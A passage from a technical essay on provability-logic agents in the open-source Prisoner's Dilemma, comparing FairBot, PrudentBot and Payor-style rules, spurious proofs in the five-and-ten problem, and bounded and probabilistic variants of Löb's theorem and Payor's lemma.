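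The author found the problem after working through the match between his simpler agent and DefectBot. To show that FairBot defects when Alice provably defects, Alice has to know that FairBot's search fails, which requires PA's consistency. She must be able to use that consistency inside her simulation of Bob, not just have it hold in the actual match, and PA doesn't prove its own consistency. He concluded that this "seems fatal" and that it helped him see why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

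In fact, the proposal does no better against anyone else. The following argument doesn't use Bob's rule at all:

1. PA ⊢ A → □A, by positive introspection, since both of Alice's conditions begin with □.
2. PA ⊢ A → □B, from the first condition and line 1.
3. PA ⊢ A → □¬□¬A, from the second condition and line 2.
4. PA ⊢ □¬□¬A → □¬□⊥, because a contradiction would prove ¬A.
5. PA ⊢ A → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4 and Gödel's second theorem.

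So if PA is consistent, this Alice defects against every partner, including her own copy. She's a complicated DefectBot.

An obvious repair is to use PA+1 for the second test, as PrudentBot does. Alice would then look for a PA proof of ¬□⊥→(□¬A→¬B). FairBot now passes, because if PA is consistent it can't prove both A and ¬A. Unfortunately, so does everyone else:

1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → A, as before, and so PA ⊢ ¬A → ¬□⊥.
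2. PA ⊢ □¬A → □¬□⊥, by necessitation and distribution, and so PA ⊢ □¬A → □⊥.
3. PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬A.

PA+1 therefore proves that Alice never *provably* defects in PA. This refutes the supposition in the second test, so the test passes vacuously, whatever Bob does. The rule then reduces to A↔□(□A→B), which cooperates with CooperateBot. The theorem of Barasz and colleagues already ruled out a better result, because the repaired rule still mentions only the two players.

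A rival proposal in the same comments, SharkBot, weakens the second test instead. As Payor reads it, SharkBot cooperates if it proves □A→B, *unless* it also proves that Bob cooperates while SharkBot provably defects:

A ↔ □(□A→B) ∧ ¬□(B∧□¬A)

SharkBot's author was "pretty sure" that it would cooperate with FairBot and with itself and defect against CooperateBot. On Payor's reading, only the prediction about CooperateBot is right. Against CooperateBot, ¬A becomes equivalent to □□¬A. □¬A implies □□¬A, and therefore ¬A. Löb's theorem then proves ¬A, so SharkBot defects and gets 3.

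SharkBot's rule reduces to A↔¬□□⊥ against FairBot. If PA is sound, SharkBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that it does, so FairBot defects and SharkBot gets 0. Like CUPOD, SharkBot cooperates because a search has failed, and its partner can't verify the failure. SharkBot defects against a copy of itself, since a proof that it cooperates would again prove PA's consistency.

Another commenter preferred SharkBot because it handles time limits on proof searches better. If its second search runs out of time, SharkBot cooperates, whereas the two-test agent defects because it treats the failure to find a proof as a sign that it can defect without penalty.

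### Proofs that make themselves true

So far, Alice has had one action to justify and a default if she fails. An agent that compares its actions faces a worse problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains with the *five-and-ten problem*. In this problem, an agent with no partner can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets.

The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though we would expect it to take the $10 because everything it needs to know is in the source code.

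Let F be "the agent takes the $5" and T be "the agent takes the $10". Let P be the sentence "F → the agent gets $5, and T → the agent gets $0".

1. PA ⊢ □P → F, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of P.
2. PA ⊢ F → P. If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5. T is then false, so T→anything is true.
3. PA ⊢ □P → P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ P, by Löb's theorem.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it has proved P. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

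Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the agent uncertain about its own behaviour often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. It can also be uncertain in the wrong way. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes left because it expects turning right to come with the other effects of the damage, it is reasoning badly about turning right.

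A more promising idea is to make the agent occasionally take a random action and learn from the result. But this teaches it what happens when it acts unpredictably. In their example, a candidate for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can read the candidate's source code. The candidate might profit from stealing as a rare random act, which the interviewer can't foresee, but would lose the job by having a policy of stealing. The same distinction matters to Alice, because her partner also responds to what he can predict from her code.

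### Playing chicken

A known remedy for proof-searching agents is to have them take any action they prove they won't take. Vladimir Slepnev described it in his 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. Before comparing anything, the agent checks, for each action, whether PA proves that it won't take that action, and if so, takes it immediately.

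If PA is sound, it has no proof that the agent won't take the $10, since the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the $10, making its conclusion false. So the agent can't use such a proof to derive "the $10 yields $0".

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows that the order of the search can serve the same purpose. It studies agents that can find out whether any sentence is provable and that know the order in which they will consider the possible payoffs. An agent that first checks whether taking the $5 provably yields $5 and taking the $10 provably yields $0 takes the $5. The result changes if the agent starts by checking the highest possible payoff for every action. If PA proved that this agent won't take the $10, PA would also prove that taking the $10 yields the highest payoff, and the agent would take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest payoff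 is the only order that guarantees these agents the best action, whatever the true payoffs are.

He doesn't find this fully satisfactory. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the extra clause if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

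*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that an agent may reach a spurious conclusion without first proving what it will do. For example, brain scans might show that a person is about to imagine the number 5, which she does only when she is going to choose it. Supposing she chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any claim about her payoff follows. But a proof that choosing 10 leads to a contradiction is also a proof that she won't choose 10. An unlimited check would find that proof, so the objection only affects agents whose checks can miss proofs.

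Alice's rule A←□(A→B) already plays chicken without an extra clause, because if she proved that she doesn't cooperate, she would also have proved A→B and would cooperate. A spurious proof that she doesn't cooperate would therefore refute itself, so the property the commenter calls "self-destructive" is a safeguard. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, a vacuous "if" leads the agent away from the action it supposes. The supposition stays false, and the spurious proof confirms itself.

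### Counterfactuals that can be false

Playing chicken stops an agent from exploiting false suppositions, but it leaves open what a true claim of dependence would be. The person who wrote the failed PrudentBot now sees this as the deeper question. He wants a way to represent that an action has a consequence, and he has decided to start from an algorithm instead of "just writing down modal agents".

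Philosophers have proposed conditionals that don't become true just because their first part is false. On the accounts that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if Alice cooperated, Bob would cooperate" is true, roughly, if Bob cooperates in the worlds most like ours in which Alice cooperates. If Bob is DefectBot, the conditional is correctly false. If he is CooperateBot, it is true, but so is "if Alice defected, Bob would cooperate", so she can safely defect.

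These accounts work well for people, but Alice is a program, and given both programs, her action is a mathematical fact. If she defects, there is no possible world where the same two programs run correctly and she cooperates, just as there is none where 2+2=5. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) describes the orthodox view that all counterfactuals with an impossible "if" part are true. So the closest-world accounts again make counterfactuals about the action Alice doesn't take vacuously true, and she needs an account that doesn't.

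Jenny argues against the orthodoxy with examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm decides which formulas of first-order logic are valid. If there were one, there would also be an algorithm for the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. It does not follow that there would be an algorithm for deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true, because that problem is harder. Jenny therefore counts the counterfactual about halting as true and the one about arithmetic as false, though both start from the same impossibility.

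To replace □A→B with a closest-world conditional, we would need to rank impossible worlds by closeness, and Alice and Bob would both have to be able to prove facts about that ranking from source code. We could try to avoid impossible worlds by using models of PA, some of which differ from ordinary arithmetic on what is provable. But against DefectBot, A is equivalent to □⊥, so Alice cooperates only in models where "PA is inconsistent" is true, and it would be strange to use those models to judge the effects of cooperating.

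A physical agent in a deterministic world raises a related difficulty. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) points out that standard theories must reject either the claim that the laws of nature would still have held if the agent had chosen differently, or the claim that the universe would still have begun in the same way. Both claims are plausible, and his account keeps both, but it holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the agent's choice. Alice would still need to know which parts of Bob's behaviour are causally independent of her choice.

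Game theorists often stipulate whether Bob's choice depends on Alice's. To check for a Nash equilibrium, they hold Bob's choice fixed while Alice considers switching, so his choice never depends on hers. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) studies a solution concept based on nearly the opposite assumption, that the players are necessarily rational and necessarily know each other's strategies. This concept repeatedly deletes outcomes that give some player less than they could guarantee themselves.

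In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which eliminates the two outcomes that give someone 0. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. This conditional is never vacuous, but it assumes that Bob would have known about a different choice and responded rationally. To use it in place of □A→B, Alice would first have to check that Bob's code meets this assumption, and DefectBot's code doesn't.

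*Functional decision theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) comes closer to Alice's situation. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an agent should ask which output of its decision function, rather than which physical action, would give the best outcome. If your twin runs the same function, changing the function's output changes what both of you do. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It supports cooperating with an exact copy, even when neither copy's action causes the other's.

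FairBot runs a different function from Alice's, one that searches for proofs about hers. The theory would have to specify what that search would find if her function returned something other than its actual output, which is again impossible. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein tried one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

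Material implication has an advantage over all these alternatives because we know how to search for proofs of it. When Bob's rule is B←□A, the statement □A→B describes a real connection that Alice can read in his code. But she can also prove □A→B when there is no such connection.

### Choosing the action with the best provable consequence

Alice's conditions apply to one game, and someone has to tell her in advance which action counts as cooperating. Abram Demski tries to remove this restriction in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. He starts from a decision procedure based on Löb's theorem. For each action, the agent looks for consequences it can prove by assuming it takes that action. It then takes the action with the most desirable provable consequence.

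Demski calls this a "weird and spooky way" to describe a fairly intuitive algorithm. He uses it to show the link with Löb's theorem, by which an agent can secure a good outcome by arranging that *believing* in the outcome would bring it about. Payor's lemma suggests arranging instead that *trust*, the agent's belief in its own reliability, would produce the outcome. Demski rewrites the procedure line by line on this basis.

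When belief means provability in PA, the two procedures appear to be closely related, because PA can pass from trust to belief by Löb's theorem. Demski hoped the version based on Payor's lemma would also suit agents that reason with probabilities, but he hasn't derived a procedure for them, and he isn't sure he has found the right analogy. His version doesn't seem to generalize Critch's strategy for groups, and he doesn't see how to make it do so without giving the agent separate data about who the other agents are. He regards such data as unnatural for an agent that should find its partners in the world itself.

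The procedure based on Löb's theorem avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants the best provable consequence in effect searches from the best outcome down, as Benson-Tilsen recommends. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 has the best consequence imaginable, so it would take the $10.

It can still go wrong in a less obvious way. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Any other action pays 5. Suppose an agent takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and let X be "the agent takes action 1". Then:

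1. PA ⊢ X → □X, by positive introspection.
2. PA ⊢ X → □(X→¬□⊥), because action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent.
3. PA ⊢ X → □¬□⊥, from lines 1 and 2, and so PA ⊢ X → □⊥.

PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent takes another action and gets 5. But PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so the universe's rule assigns 10 to action 1. Playing chicken doesn't help, because X is equivalent to □⊥, which PA can't refute. The proof takes only three lines, so we can't dismiss it as unusually long either. The post argues that in cases like this we should trust our intuition that the proved consequence isn't a real one.

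An agent that searched for proofs in PA+1 would prove that action 1 yields 10 points, and would take it. Demski complained about the choice between two trusted systems, and here that choice makes a difference of 5 points even without a partner.

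## Whether the conditions define different agents in arithmetic

In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* treated FairBot and the agent that proves □A→B as different kinds of fair player. Its author, who writes as transhumanist atom understander, had changed his mind by July, when he published *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. In another post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, he reports that a third rule also defines FairBot and wonders whether there are others. All three rules do define the same agent if they are two-way and proofs can be of any length.

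### One equation, one solution

Suppose we have chosen both programs. B is then a definite sentence of arithmetic, however Bob's program arrives at his move, and each rule is an equation in which A is the unknown:

A ↔ □(A→B)

A ↔ □(□A→B)

A ↔ □(A↔B)

The first two are Payor's. The third appears to be the rule from an early post by Vladimir Slepnev, whose agent cooperates if and only if it proves that both players will make the same choice.

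FairBot cooperates when □B holds, so we put □B in place of A in each equation:

□B ↔ □(□B→B)

□B ↔ □(□□B→B)

□B ↔ □(□B↔B)

PA proves all three equivalences for every sentence B. The left-to-right directions are easy. A proof of B extends to a proof of any conditional whose consequent is B. For Slepnev's rule, positive introspection also gives a proof of □B, so PA proves both sides of the inner ↔.

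From right to left, Payor's A→B gives □(□B→B)→□B, which is the form of Löb's theorem that PA can prove about itself. The other conditions reduce to this case. A proof of □□B→B yields a proof of □B→B because □B implies □□B, and □B↔B includes □B→B.

So □B solves each equation. Alice's own A solves her equation too, because that is how her program works. It remains to show that an equation of this kind can't have two different solutions. Write f(A) for the right-hand side, and suppose that A and A′ both solve the equation:

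1. PA ⊢ □(A↔A′) → (f(A)↔f(A′)). The unknown appears only inside □, and once PA has proved that two sentences are equivalent, it can swap one for the other in any proof.
2. PA ⊢ □(A↔A′) → (A↔A′), because A is equivalent to f(A) and A′ to f(A′).
3. PA ⊢ A↔A′, by Löb's theorem.

Now let A′ be □B. The conclusion is A↔□B, which is FairBot's definition, and we have assumed nothing about Bob.

The unknown has to be inside □ for this to work. Every sentence solves A↔A, and none solves A↔¬A.

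Uniqueness also resolves a worry in *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, that mutual defection between fair players looks just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, its rule becomes A↔□A. Only a provable A solves this equation, even though it looks as if A could be either true or false. Substituting a contradiction for A gives ⊥↔□⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA can't prove it. Logicians call a sentence that asserts its own provability a Henkin sentence, and Löb showed, in the same paper as his theorem, that such sentences are provable.

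The programs still differ in their text. CliqueBot would tell them apart, and so might any other Bob who responds to how Alice's code is written. B might then be true in one match and false in the other, though in each match Alice cooperates exactly when PA proves B. A Bob who responds only to what is provable about Alice's choices, as FairBot and PrudentBot do, can't tell the programs apart, so the outcome is the same whichever rule she uses.

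### Only half of the equivalence needs Löb's theorem

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* says that proving the two definitions of fairness equivalent requires Löb's theorem, which its author calls "magic". That is true in one direction only. Start with A↔□(□A→B) and derive FairBot's rule:

1. PA ⊢ □B → □(□A→B), and so PA ⊢ □B → A, by Alice's rule.
2. PA ⊢ A → □B. This is Payor's proof that the agent is unexploitable, which uses positive introspection but not Löb's theorem.

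Together these give A↔□B. The same two steps work for A↔□(A→B).

For the converse, we assume A↔□B and must show that Alice cooperates whenever she can prove □A→B. This means deriving □B from □(□□B→B), which does require Löb's theorem. The earlier one-world model, in which the world is accessible from itself and both players defect, satisfies FairBot's rule but not Payor's. So for a reasoner without Löb's theorem, Payor's rules are strictly stronger than FairBot's.

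Slepnev's rule lacks this advantage. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves B, and A↔□(A↔B) reduces to A↔□A, the Henkin sentence again. Proving that his agent cooperates with CooperateBot therefore still requires Löb's theorem.

In Payor's picture of a discussion that goes on day after day, □P is true today if P was true on every earlier day. FairBot therefore cooperates today if Bob has cooperated on every earlier day. A comment under *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes FairBot's behavior as that of an unforgiving player, which defects forever once someone has defected against it.

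The agent that proves □A→B behaves just as FairBot does, although its condition looks more lenient. It defects only after a *betrayal*, meaning a day on which Bob defected although Alice had cooperated on every day before. On the first day Bob defects, there has been no betrayal yet, so Alice has cooperated on every earlier day and his defection is a betrayal. She therefore defects on every later day, as FairBot does. The argument needs a *first* defection, which is guaranteed only because there was a first day. In this picture, Löb's theorem amounts to the existence of that first day.

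The argument also needs positive introspection, meaning that □ covers every earlier day and not just yesterday. If □ covered only yesterday, the two agents would behave differently. According to the comment, FairBot would play tit-for-tat, copying Bob's last move, so against DefectBot it would cooperate on the first day and defect ever after. The other agent would cooperate on day 1, defect on days 2 and 3, cooperate on days 4 and 5, and keep switching every two days. It would return to cooperating because it does not count Bob's defection as a betrayal if it had itself defected the day before that.

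### Other agents that are fair

Because FairBot kept appearing under different descriptions, *Is there only one FairBot?* conjectures that any unexploitable modal agent of *rank 0* that cooperates with its own copy must be FairBot. Barasz and colleagues use this term for an agent that judges its partner only by their match with each other, using unlimited proof searches.

A reply under the post, worked out with some help from the AI system Claude, confirms the guess for rules with one layer of □ and refutes it for rules with two. Both arguments are short enough to check, so I don't need to take them on trust.

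With one layer, and after removing any mention of the agent's own action, a rule can depend only on whether PA proves B, whether it proves ¬B, and whether it is inconsistent. That leaves four situations:

| Situation | Can an unexploitable agent cooperate here? |
|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | Yes, because this never happens |
| PA is consistent and proves B | Yes, because Bob does cooperate |
| PA is consistent and proves ¬B | No, because DefectBot would exploit it |
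| PA is consistent and proves neither | No, because a Bob who cooperates only on finding a contradiction in PA would exploit it |

A rule picks which of the four situations to cooperate in, so there are sixteen rules. Four of them are safe. Of these four, one never cooperates and another cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so both defect in practice. FairBot cooperates in both safe situations, because an inconsistent PA would also prove B.

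The fourth rule is A↔□B∧¬□⊥, which is FairBot with the added condition that PA is consistent. This agent treats CooperateBot and DefectBot exactly as FairBot does, but it defects against its own copy. A proof in PA that the copy cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove that the copy cooperates. FairBot is the only one of the four that passes.

With two layers, the reply's counterexample is

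A ↔ □□B

This agent cooperates if PA proves that PA proves B. It is unexploitable, because if PA is sound then □□B implies □B, and □B implies B. It cooperates with a copy of itself, and the proof is the same as for two FairBots except for one extra use of positive introspection to get from □(A∧B) to □□A∧□□B.

If PA is sound, □□B is true exactly when □B is. Given the same facts about Bob, the new agent therefore acts the same as FairBot, and the two differ only in what others can prove about them.

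PrudentBot distinguishes the new agent from FairBot. It tests whether PA+1 proves that its partner defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥, which PA+1's extra axiom rules out. The new agent cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥, i.e. if PA proves its own inconsistency. PA+1 would be inconsistent in exactly that case, so to rule it out PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects against the new agent, the new agent defects in return, and each gets 1. FairBot and PrudentBot get 2 each.

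The reply also lists agents made by adding more boxes, and a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. This last agent also behaves differently from FairBot, since it cooperates with the unlimited CUPOD, whose cooperation depends on PA being consistent.

The post explains the match with PrudentBot in terms of safety. The new agent is unexploitable, but PA+1 can't prove this because it can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. This is correct, but the same is true of FairBot with other partners. Suppose Bob cooperates if and only if he finds a contradiction in PA. Then B is □⊥, and FairBot cooperates if and only if □□⊥. PA+1 proves that Bob defects but can't prove that FairBot does. So PA+1 doesn't prove that FairBot is unexploitable in general. It proves only that FairBot is safe against DefectBot, and that is the one match PrudentBot examines.

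Another reader asked about an agent that first looks for a proof shorter than 1,000 symbols that it defects while its partner cooperates. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise, it follows FairBot's rule. The author referred the reader to the definitions in the tournament paper, which exclude this agent because a modal agent's proof searches have no length limit.

If the limit is high enough (1,000 symbols may well be too few), the agent finds such a proof against CooperateBot by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, and takes the 3. No such proof exists against FairBot, because FairBot is unexploitable, and PA can confirm this by checking every short proof. Both programs then follow FairBot's rule, so they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues proved that no rule with unlimited searches can both exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot without looking at a third program. The shortage of fair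 agents results partly from ignoring proof length.

### Why equivalent rules allow different proofs

The equivalence doesn't apply to one-way rules, which are implications rather than equations and can have many solutions. For example, CooperateBot satisfies A←□(□A→B). The equivalence also doesn't carry over directly to agents that read only proofs up to some length, like those in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, because the shortest proof of A→B may fit within the limit when the shortest proof of B doesn't. It depends on Löb's theorem, so it breaks down for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes the same problem for the link between its own two decision procedures.

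Even for unlimited searches in PA, a proof can be much easier to build from one rule than from an equivalent one. We can turn any proof from one rule into a proof from the other, but we may have to insert the proof that the two are equivalent. If Alice's code contains FairBot's rule, a proof of mutual cooperation has to use Löb's theorem and its self-referring sentence S. If her code instead contains A↔□(A→B), then A→B can serve as S, as X→P did for the trigger, so her programmer has already supplied the self-referring sentence.

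In the possible-worlds posts, cooperation appears two worlds deep for Payor's rule and four for FairBot's, and *How to read tableaux* says that the more complicated definition reveals a simpler mechanism. Since the two rules define the same agent, the difference is in how much of the argument each definition already contains, not in how easily the agent cooperates. The shorter argument is still a good reason to prefer Payor's definition when explaining *why* fair agents cooperate, just as a mathematician may prefer one of two equivalent definitions because the important theorems follow from it quickly.

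In a working program, the two rules may lead to different behavior, not just different explanations of it. A commenter under *Is there only one FairBot?* wrote both agents as short programs that hand a statement to a theorem prover. The prover must always halt and never affirm anything false, but it can be weak. Suppose it can recognize a rule in Bob's code but can't carry out an argument by Löb's theorem. If Bob's rule is to cooperate when there is a proof that Alice cooperates, the prover will find □A→B, because that is Bob's rule, but it may never find B. In that case, Alice would cooperate under Payor's rule and defect under FairBot's, although they are the same rule in arithmetic.

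## Whether the conditions differ for limited proofs and for probabilities

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and most reasoners act on what they think is likely without waiting for a proof. Limiting the proof search and replacing proofs with probabilities both separate FairBot's rule from Payor's, but in different ways.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

Write □[k]P for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Critch (2016) showed that the three principles behind Löb's theorem still hold for this bounded □, but that each has a cost in characters:

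- *Distribution*: a proof of P→Q with a characters and a proof of P with b characters combine into a proof of Q with a+b characters, plus a constant.
- *Necessitation*: if P has a proof of k characters, PA can prove that it does in e(k) characters, where e depends on the proof system.
- *Positive introspection*: PA ⊢ □[k]P → □[e(k)]□[k]P.

Critch expects e(k) to be at most proportional to k in systems designed for easy checking.

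His bounded theorem concerns a family of sentences P(k), one for each number k. Let f be a computable function that grows faster than e applied to any multiple of log k. If

PA ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)]P(k) → P(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves P(k) for every k above k̂. The logarithm comes from the length of k itself. A proof about P(k) has to write k down, which takes about log k digits. The proof is the usual one for Löb's theorem, with a self-referring sentence for each k and a running count of characters. Above k̂, the allowance f(k) covers every step. Critch proves that k̂ exists but doesn't calculate it.

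Let P(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P(k) that is at most k characters long, so □[k]P(k)→P(k), and the theorem applies with f(k)=k. The two copies therefore cooperate when k is above k̂. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a blog post about this result, Critch concludes that the odd behaviour of these agents doesn't come from infinite computing power.

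Suppose Alice and Bob have different limits. Alice reads proofs of up to 1,000 characters, and Bob's limit is a number with 2,000 digits. Bob's code contains that number, so a proof about Bob may be too long for Alice just because it has to mention his limit. Critch solves this by letting each agent add an allowance G(ℓ) to its limit, where ℓ is the length of its partner's code. If e is proportional to k, an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² is enough, which is about six million extra characters for a partner with 1,000 characters of code. Any two agents that cooperate on finding a proof within their extended limits then cooperate with each other, even if their limits and code differ, provided both basic limits are above some threshold.

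The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), presents the theorem as applying to verification software and theorem provers. Barasz and colleagues said in 2014 that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for programs with limited searches, and Critch proved this for the central case.

### Payor's lemma with a limit

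Nobody appears to have published a bounded version of Payor's lemma with the proof lengths worked out. The closest attempts are two sketches in the comments under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

One is a conjecture, offered with an apology for not having done the calculations. Roughly, if there is a short proof that P is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of P implies P", then P has a proof of medium length. The basic argument is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the agents' rule gives

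PA ⊢ □[m](□[j]P→P) → P,

so that they search up to m characters and suppose a proof of up to j characters. Then:

1. PA ⊢ □[j]P → □[j+c](□[j]P→P). A proof of P becomes a proof of □[j]P→P if we add one step, which costs some small number c of characters.
2. PA ⊢ □[j]P → P, by the agents' rule, as long as m is at least j+c.
3. Lines 1 and 2 are a proof of □[j]P→P. If this proof fits within m characters, the agents find it, and P is true.

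The search limit m therefore has to be a little larger than the supposed length j. The argument needs neither a self-referring sentence nor bounded positive introspection.

If m is much larger than j, Alice is no longer safe. Let her rule be A ↔ □[m](□[j]A→B), and let Bob be DefectBot. A long enough proof can check every text of up to j characters, one at a time. If one of them is a proof of A, then A is true, so Alice cooperates and gets 0. If none of them is, the check proves ¬□[j]A and therefore □[j]A→B, so if m is large enough to include the check, Alice again cooperates and gets 0.

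A commenter under Critch's post worried about this "self-destructive" behaviour. Payor's answer applies only to agents with unlimited proof searches because, as he says in the same comment, for a finite k PA can prove that A has no proof of up to k characters.

To keep Alice safe, j has to be large enough to allow a proof that her search succeeded. If she finds a proof within m characters, PA can prove A in about e(m)+c characters. If j is at least that large, □[j]A is true whenever she cooperates, and since she has proved □[j]A→B, Bob cooperates too. But this requires j to be larger than m, while line 2 requires m to be larger than j.

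The other sketch in the comments gets around this conflict. Its agent tries search lengths i from 1 up to its limit k, and at each length it supposes a slightly longer proof of its own cooperation:

A ↔ for some i ≤ k, □[i](□[i+C]A→B)

The reasoning is that if Alice can prove in i characters that Bob would reciprocate, proving that she cooperates takes only a constant C more characters. By Critch's analysis, the extra length is probably a multiple of i rather than a constant, so i+C should be e(i)+C. With that change, Alice is safe for the reason just given.

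She also cooperates with a Bob who uses the same rule. Suppose A has a proof of s characters. Bob can add c characters to turn it into a proof that A follows from his own provable cooperation. If his limit allows proofs of s+c characters, he cooperates. PA has a proof of this whose length grows only with the number of digits in the two limits, so Alice finds it early in her search. The comment claims that the two agents cooperate if both limits are large enough and defect otherwise.

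The simpler condition A→B avoids the safety problem. If Alice cooperates only on a proof of A→B, then A→B is true whenever she cooperates, and so Bob cooperates too, whatever her limit is. But this condition makes cooperation somewhat harder to achieve. The Löb-free proof uses positive introspection to show that if Alice cooperates, PA can prove that she does, and the bounded version of this step takes e(m) characters. So if Alice reads proofs of up to m characters, Bob has to be able to read proofs somewhat longer than e(m). If the two have the same limit, this argument fails, and we need Critch's theorem and a large enough limit instead.

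A bounded version of Payor's lemma could let an agent start cooperating at a much lower search limit if it shortened the proof the agent needs. In a brute-force search with an alphabet of 50 symbols, every extra character makes the search 50 times longer. Critch's count of six lines against eighteen suggests that the saving could be large, but the search time depends on the number of characters, not lines. We can't say how far apart the two thresholds are until someone calculates them.

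### Replacing proofs with probabilities

Now suppose that Alice acts on what she considers likely. Read □P as "the agent's probability for P is above t", where t is a fixed threshold such as 0.85. Necessitation is still reasonable, since an agent can give probability 1 to whatever it has proved. But distribution fails. Here is a case where P and P→Q each have probability 0.9:

| P | Q | P→Q | Probability |
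|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.8 |
| true | false | false | 0.1 |
| false | false | true | 0.1 |

Q is true only in the first row, so its probability is 0.8. An agent with a threshold of 0.85 believes P and P→Q but not Q. In general, if P and P→Q both have probability above t, we can conclude only that Q has probability above 2t−1. Each further step in an argument can lower this bound. If the premise and five successive implications each have probability 0.9, we can conclude only that the final statement has probability at least 0.4.

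Löb's theorem fails too. Under the theorem, an agent that believes □P→P ("if I believe P, then P") also believes P. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that this is clearly wrong for probabilities, since you can think your belief about something is very probably accurate while thinking the thing itself is very improbable. For example, let P be "this fair die will show a six". Alice knows that she gives P a probability of 1/6, so she is sure that she doesn't believe P. She is therefore also sure of □P→P, because its first part is false, but she still has no reason to expect a six.

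This reasoning doesn't work in PA, because PA can't prove that it doesn't prove P. The commenter who safely asserted "if I tell you that 2+2=3, then 2+2=3" was reasoning like Alice.

For probabilities, the proof of Löb's theorem first runs into a problem at line 2. That line derives belief in P from beliefs in □S→P and □S, but the resulting probability of P may fall below the threshold.

### The weaker rule behind Payor's lemma

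The proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only once, to get from □P to □(□P→P). P logically implies □P→P, because a conditional is true whenever its consequent is true. So □P→P is at least as probable as P, and if P meets the probability threshold, □P→P does too.

In March 2023 Abram Demski therefore proposed replacing distribution with a rule now called *weak distribution*, under which PA ⊢ □P→□Q whenever PA ⊢ P→Q. The implication has to be a theorem, not just something the agent considers likely. With this change, the six-line proof of Payor's lemma works as before.

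We still need a consistent logic that contains these rules. Finding one is difficult because the agent assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, which can easily produce paradoxes. Yudhister Kumar tried to supply such a logic in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (November 2023), using a system that Paul Christiano had described in 2012. Under the system's central *reflection principle*, if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, then the agent is certain that it does. Requiring the bounds to be strict avoids the paradoxes, because an agent whose probability is exactly 0.9 may be unsure whether it is slightly more.

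Kumar derives both rules from this principle. Necessitation follows because a provable sentence has probability 1, so the agent is certain that its probability is above t. For weak distribution, he argues that if P→Q is certain, Q is at least as probable as P, so if P's probability is above t, Q's is too.

Demski objected in the comments that the derivation treats "provable" and "has probability 1" as interchangeable, and they aren't. His counterexample is a sentence L equivalent to "L has probability below 1". If L had probability below 1, the agent would be certain of that, which would give L probability 1. So L has probability 1. This makes L false, so a sound system doesn't prove it.

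The argument for weak distribution also has a smaller gap. When P and Q both have probability exactly t, the reflection principle doesn't apply, and the agent might think that P's probability is just above t and Q's just below. An obvious repair for both problems is to add the two rules as axioms, but nobody seems to have published a proof that the reflection principle remains consistent with them.

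### A→B and □A→B for uncertain agents

Suppose two FairBots in Christiano's logic share a probability function, and each cooperates if and only if the probability that the other cooperates is above 0.9. If the function assigns probability 0 to each agent's cooperation, both defect, and their expectations are correct. Löb's theorem rules out this outcome in PA, but nothing rules it out in this logic.

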